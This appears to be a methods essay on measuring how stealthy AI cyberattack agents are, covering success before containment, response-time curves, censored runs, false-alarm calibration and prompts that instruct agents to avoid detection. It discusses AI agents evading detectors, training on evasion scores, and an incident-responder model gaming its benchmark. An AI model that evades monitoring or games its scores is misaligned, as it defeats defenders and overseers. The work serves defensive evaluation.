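Recording success and detection separately loses the least information. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) recorded both for 20 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a range with an AI defender. All ten runs on an enterprise network ended in compromise, and none of the ten on a military network counted as a win for the attacker. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still took over every host. On the military network, the defender sometimes took more than half an hour to notice anything, but network segmentation still held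 the attacker back. Balassone and colleagues conclude that detection time was a poor predictor of the outcome, which a score combining success and detection would have hidden.

Separate success and alert percentages don't show which runs had both. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs and raise alerts in half. If one raises alerts only when it succeeds and the other only when it fails, the second is far more dangerous, but their published percentages would be identical. The tester therefore needs to keep each run's success time and alert time together.

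### Success before containment

The lead time, from the first alert to the objective, is eight minutes in six of the ten runs and minus six in one. Whether eight minutes is enough depends on the defender's response time, meaning the time from the first alert until the defender has cut off the agent's access. A run counts as a *success before containment* if

time of objective < time of first alert + response time

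or, equivalently, if the lead time is shorter than the response time. A run that reaches the objective without an alert always counts, and a run that never reaches it never does.

With a five-minute response, the defender cuts off the agent at minute 11 in the six runs with an early alert, three minutes before it would have reached the objective. The runs with a late alert or no alert still succeed, so the rate of success before containment is 2 out of 10, or 20%. With a thirty-minute response, the defender would cut off the agent at minute 36 in those six runs, long after it had reached the objective. All eight successful runs then count, so the score is 80%.

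The agent did the same things in both cases, so neither number is its "true" stealth score. A tester should publish a curve of success before containment over a range of response times. In this example, the curve stays at 20% for responses of up to eight minutes, then jumps to 80%. Real runs would have more varied timings and a more gradual curve.

The curve includes two of the simpler measures. At a response time of zero, it gives the success rate when every run ends at its first alert, and for very slow responses it approaches the plain success rate. Defenders can also use the value at zero, which is the share of runs that even an instant response would not have stopped. Only earlier or better alerts would help with those runs.

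Readers can then look up their own response time, but few published figures exist to guide them. AISI's response in July 2026 took up to an hour, which would be far too slow on this curve.

An average response time can be misleading too. Suppose a company cuts off access in five minutes for half of its alerts and in thirty minutes for the rest. The curve gives success rates of 20% and 80% at those response times, so the company should expect the agent to succeed in about 50% of runs. If the company instead looked up its average response time of 17.5 minutes, it would read 80% from the curve.

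The score is just as sensitive to how the time of the first alert is defined. If minute 6 is when the agent made the suspicious request, and the alert reaches the defender five minutes later, a five-minute response ends at minute 16, and success before containment rises from 20% to 80%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of detectors and AI analysts, handles this well by including both the delay in delivering log records and the wait in the detector's queue in its time to detect. Balassone and colleagues define first detection more loosely, as an alert, a log entry or a defensive action. By that definition, almost any agent would be detected at its first request, because CloudTrail would log it.

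Not every alert starts a response. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes a team that reviewed an intrusion by an AI agent: "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." No single event had been serious enough to page anyone. The account comes from a page promoting a course, but Hugging Face's intrusion involved the same problem. A tester can account for this by drawing two curves, one timed from the first alert of any kind and the other from the first alert severe enough to page someone.

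### What if containment fails?

The calculation assumes that containment works and that the agent can do nothing more once the response time has passed. This often overestimates the defender, because deactivating a key may leave an existing session open, and the agent may hold a second credential that nobody has noticed. The true success rate at a given response time could then be higher than the curve shows.

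Containment can also be too broad, as when a responder stops an intruder by cutting off every employee. *OpenSec* (2026) tests AI models as incident responders, giving them a point for each correct containment action and subtracting half a point for each wrong one. But it caps the deductions and does not penalise a failure to contain the attacker. As the paper acknowledges, a model that tries every available action can therefore get a high score "despite operational failure".

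Testers can check the assumption by actually cutting off access in a few extra runs. If the agent often recovers, they should publish the recovery rate next to the curve. They should also count the legitimate users who lost access.

### Runs that end before an alert

A run may produce no alert because the agent was quiet or because the tester stopped watching too soon. Balassone and colleagues' results include both kinds of run. They mention three runs in the text in which the defender never detected the attacker, but list four in their table. Three further runs have no detection time because a console crashed, the defender's session ended early or the attack reached a stalemate. The attacker took over two hosts after the defender's session ended early, but that run still counts as a marginal win for the defender.

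Time-to-event methods, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, make better use of such runs. A run contributes to the estimate for as long as the tester was watching it. Afterwards it counts neither as detected nor as undetected. For the ten runs, assuming the tester watched the remaining runs until at least minute 20, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At minute 6, all ten runs are under observation and six raise their first alert. The share without an alert falls to 4/10, or 40%.
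2. At minute 10, the two unsuccessful runs end without an alert and leave the calculation.
3. At minute 20, two runs without an alert are still under observation and one of them raises its first. The share without an alert falls to 40% × 1/2 = 20%.

The estimated chance of an alert by minute 20 is therefore 80%. This is called a Kaplan–Meier estimate. Treating the two short runs as permanently undetected would give 7/10, or 70%, and discarding them would give 7/8, or 88%.

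The method assumes that runs that ended early would have raised alerts at about the same rate as the others. This is doubtful if an agent stopped because it was stuck, and even more doubtful if the tester stops every run when the agent reaches its objective. The fastest agent would then have the least time to raise an alert and would look the stealthiest. It is better to watch every run for the same length of time, even after the agent has finished.

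Success before containment is less demanding to score, because alerts raised after the objective is reached can't change the result. The tester only has to know whether an alert came before the objective and how long before. But a failure to reach the objective always depends on the limits of the test. In its April 2026 evaluation, AISI gave each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more. A tester should report such a failure as not reaching the objective within that token limit.

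### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Almost any detector can gain lead time by raising alerts more readily. Suppose a lower threshold moves the first alert from minute 6 to minute 2 in the six runs. With a ten-minute response, success before containment falls from 80% to 20%. But if false alarms also rise from 10 a day to 200, and each takes ten minutes to check, the analysts' daily work on them grows from 100 minutes to 33 hours, so they could not keep responding in ten minutes.

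For this reason, a tester should set the detectors to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their curves. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses a similar method. It ranks each detector's alerts from most to least suspicious and counts the attacks the detector finds before it exceeds ten false positives a day. The researchers also set thresholds on separate calibration data before scoring the test data. If they chose a threshold after seeing the attacks, they could pick one that favored their results.

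Customers can't adjust the threshold of GuardDuty's anomaly model, so a tester can measure how many false alarms it raises on the range and set the other detectors to raise the same number.

Even small error rates in detection can change which defender looks best. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) compared four simulated defenders, first with perfect detection and then with a 1% rate of both false positives and false negatives. Of the factors examined, including where the attacker started and how it behaved, only these errors had a statistically significant effect on the defenders' scores. Two defenders did well under perfect detection by disabling the attacker's first machine almost immediately, but the defender trained to expect errors did better than both when errors were present. The study simulated a network rather than a cloud account, but its results are a good reason to distrust comparisons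 in which defenders had perfect alerts.

### How much can ten runs show?

If an agent raises no alerts in ten runs, the true share of runs with an alert could still be substantial. Suppose that share is p. The chance of seeing no alerts in ten independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If ten runs produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs without an alert.

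The scores in the example are equally uncertain. Two successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%, and eight in ten give about 44% to 97%. AISI's result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, three successes in ten runs, has an interval of about 7% to 65%. A curve drawn from so few runs should show these intervals so that readers don't overestimate its precision.

Comparing agents is harder still. If one agent raises alerts in three of ten runs and another in none of ten, that is only weak evidence that the second is stealthier. If the two were equally noisy and three of their 20 runs raised alerts, all three would belong to the same agent about one time in five by chance.

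These calculations also treat the runs as independent samples from one test range. More runs on that range will narrow the interval, but they won't show how the agent would do in an account with different permissions or detectors. After a few dozen runs, testing on a second range will probably be more informative than another batch on the first.

### Default behaviour and capability

A low alert rate can mean that an agent is quiet by habit or that it can be quiet when it tries. To separate these, a tester can run the same model under three prompts that differ by one sentence:

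- a neutral prompt that gives the objective and doesn't mention detection
- the same prompt with a notice that the account is monitored
- the same prompt with an instruction to avoid detection

The neutral prompt measures default behaviour, which matters most to a company that deploys its own agents. The notice shows whether the agent behaves differently when it knows it may be watched, as most intruders would assume they are. The instruction gives a first lower bound on capability, since a more skilful operator might get more out of the model.

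No published cloud test appears to compare all three. Tracebit's warning about deception, which sharply reduced full compromises, is similar to the monitoring notice. A notice that makes an agent give up will lower the alert rate without making the agent stealthier, so the tester has to measure success and alerts together under each prompt. An agent that refuses the task also raises no alerts, so the tester should report refusals separately for each prompt.

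Success before containment can reveal that an agent has become more dangerous to a well-defended company even though its plain success rate has fallen. Suppose the agent from the example is told to avoid detection and reaches its objective in only six of ten runs, but five of those six raise no alert. Its plain success rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, while its success before containment with a five-minute response has risen from 20% to at least 50%.

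The wording of the instruction also matters, and a tester who wants to measure evasion should ask for it explicitly. Balassone and colleagues told their agents to imitate particular state-backed hacking groups, some of them known for staying hidden, but none of the agents used the concealment methods those groups are known for. In the enterprise network, the agent imitating the most secretive group went undetected for two hours against one defender but only 35 minutes against another. Telling an agent to imitate a stealthy group is evidently not the same as telling it to avoid alerts. Agents can also misread a general request for caution. Dawson and Wood describe a StealthBench run in which Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing that it should be careful, by which it meant saving its limited number of requests.

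### Should anyone measure deliberate evasion?

The best argument for telling the model to avoid detection is that real attackers will do the same. A test with only a neutral prompt could find that a model sets off many alerts and falsely reassure people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances of success. To make those improvements, defenders need to know what current alerts miss. AI developers whose safety thresholds mention hard-to-detect intrusions need the same evidence.

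A score for evasion can also serve as a training signal. *Catch Me If You Can* used its score to teach a simulated attacker by trial and error. Balassone and colleagues suggest, as a natural next step, letting AI attackers and defenders train each other through repeated play, though they haven't tried it. Dawson and Wood released StealthBench partly to support the development of "stealth-aware agents" for authorised security testing, but the same training would presumably be useful to criminals.

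When a model is trained on an evasion score, real improvement is a worse outcome than gaming. Gaming usually produces a system that scores well and performs badly, like the incident responder that contains everything. But a model trained to reach its objective before containment would learn what an intruder needs. A developer could cause some of this unintentionally, for example by penalising its coding agent for every security alert because customers found the alerts annoying.

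Publishing a table of which rules fired and which did not would help defenders repair their detection, but it would also help attackers find where coverage is thin. Keeping the table secret offers limited protection, because attackers can buy many of the same products and test them privately. Publishing it still seems unwise, because it would save them that work.

On balance, deliberate evasion is worth measuring, in a small number of tightly contained runs by people who don't train the model. The tester can publish the curve for each prompt, because it shows how much warning defenders would have had but not how the agent avoided alerts. Transcripts from runs with the evasion instruction, and results for individual detection rules, should go to the detector's maker and a few independent reviewers, and should stay out of training data. Outsiders can't check this unpublished material, so the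 reviewers should be free to say publicly whether the results support the tester's claims.

### What an evaluator should report

- The model version, the objective, the agent's starting access, and the limits on time and tokens.
- The exact prompt for each condition, with the number of runs, refusals and technical failures.
- The logs collected, the detectors and rules enabled, their versions, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary activity.
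- For each run, the time of the objective, the time of the first alert at each severity, and when and why observation ended.
- The success rate and the share of runs with an alert, along with the number of runs that had both.
- Success before containment across a range of response times, with confidence intervals.
- The assumption that containment works, and the results of any runs in which the tester really cut off the agent's access.
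- Which results the evaluator has withheld, why, and who has reviewed them.
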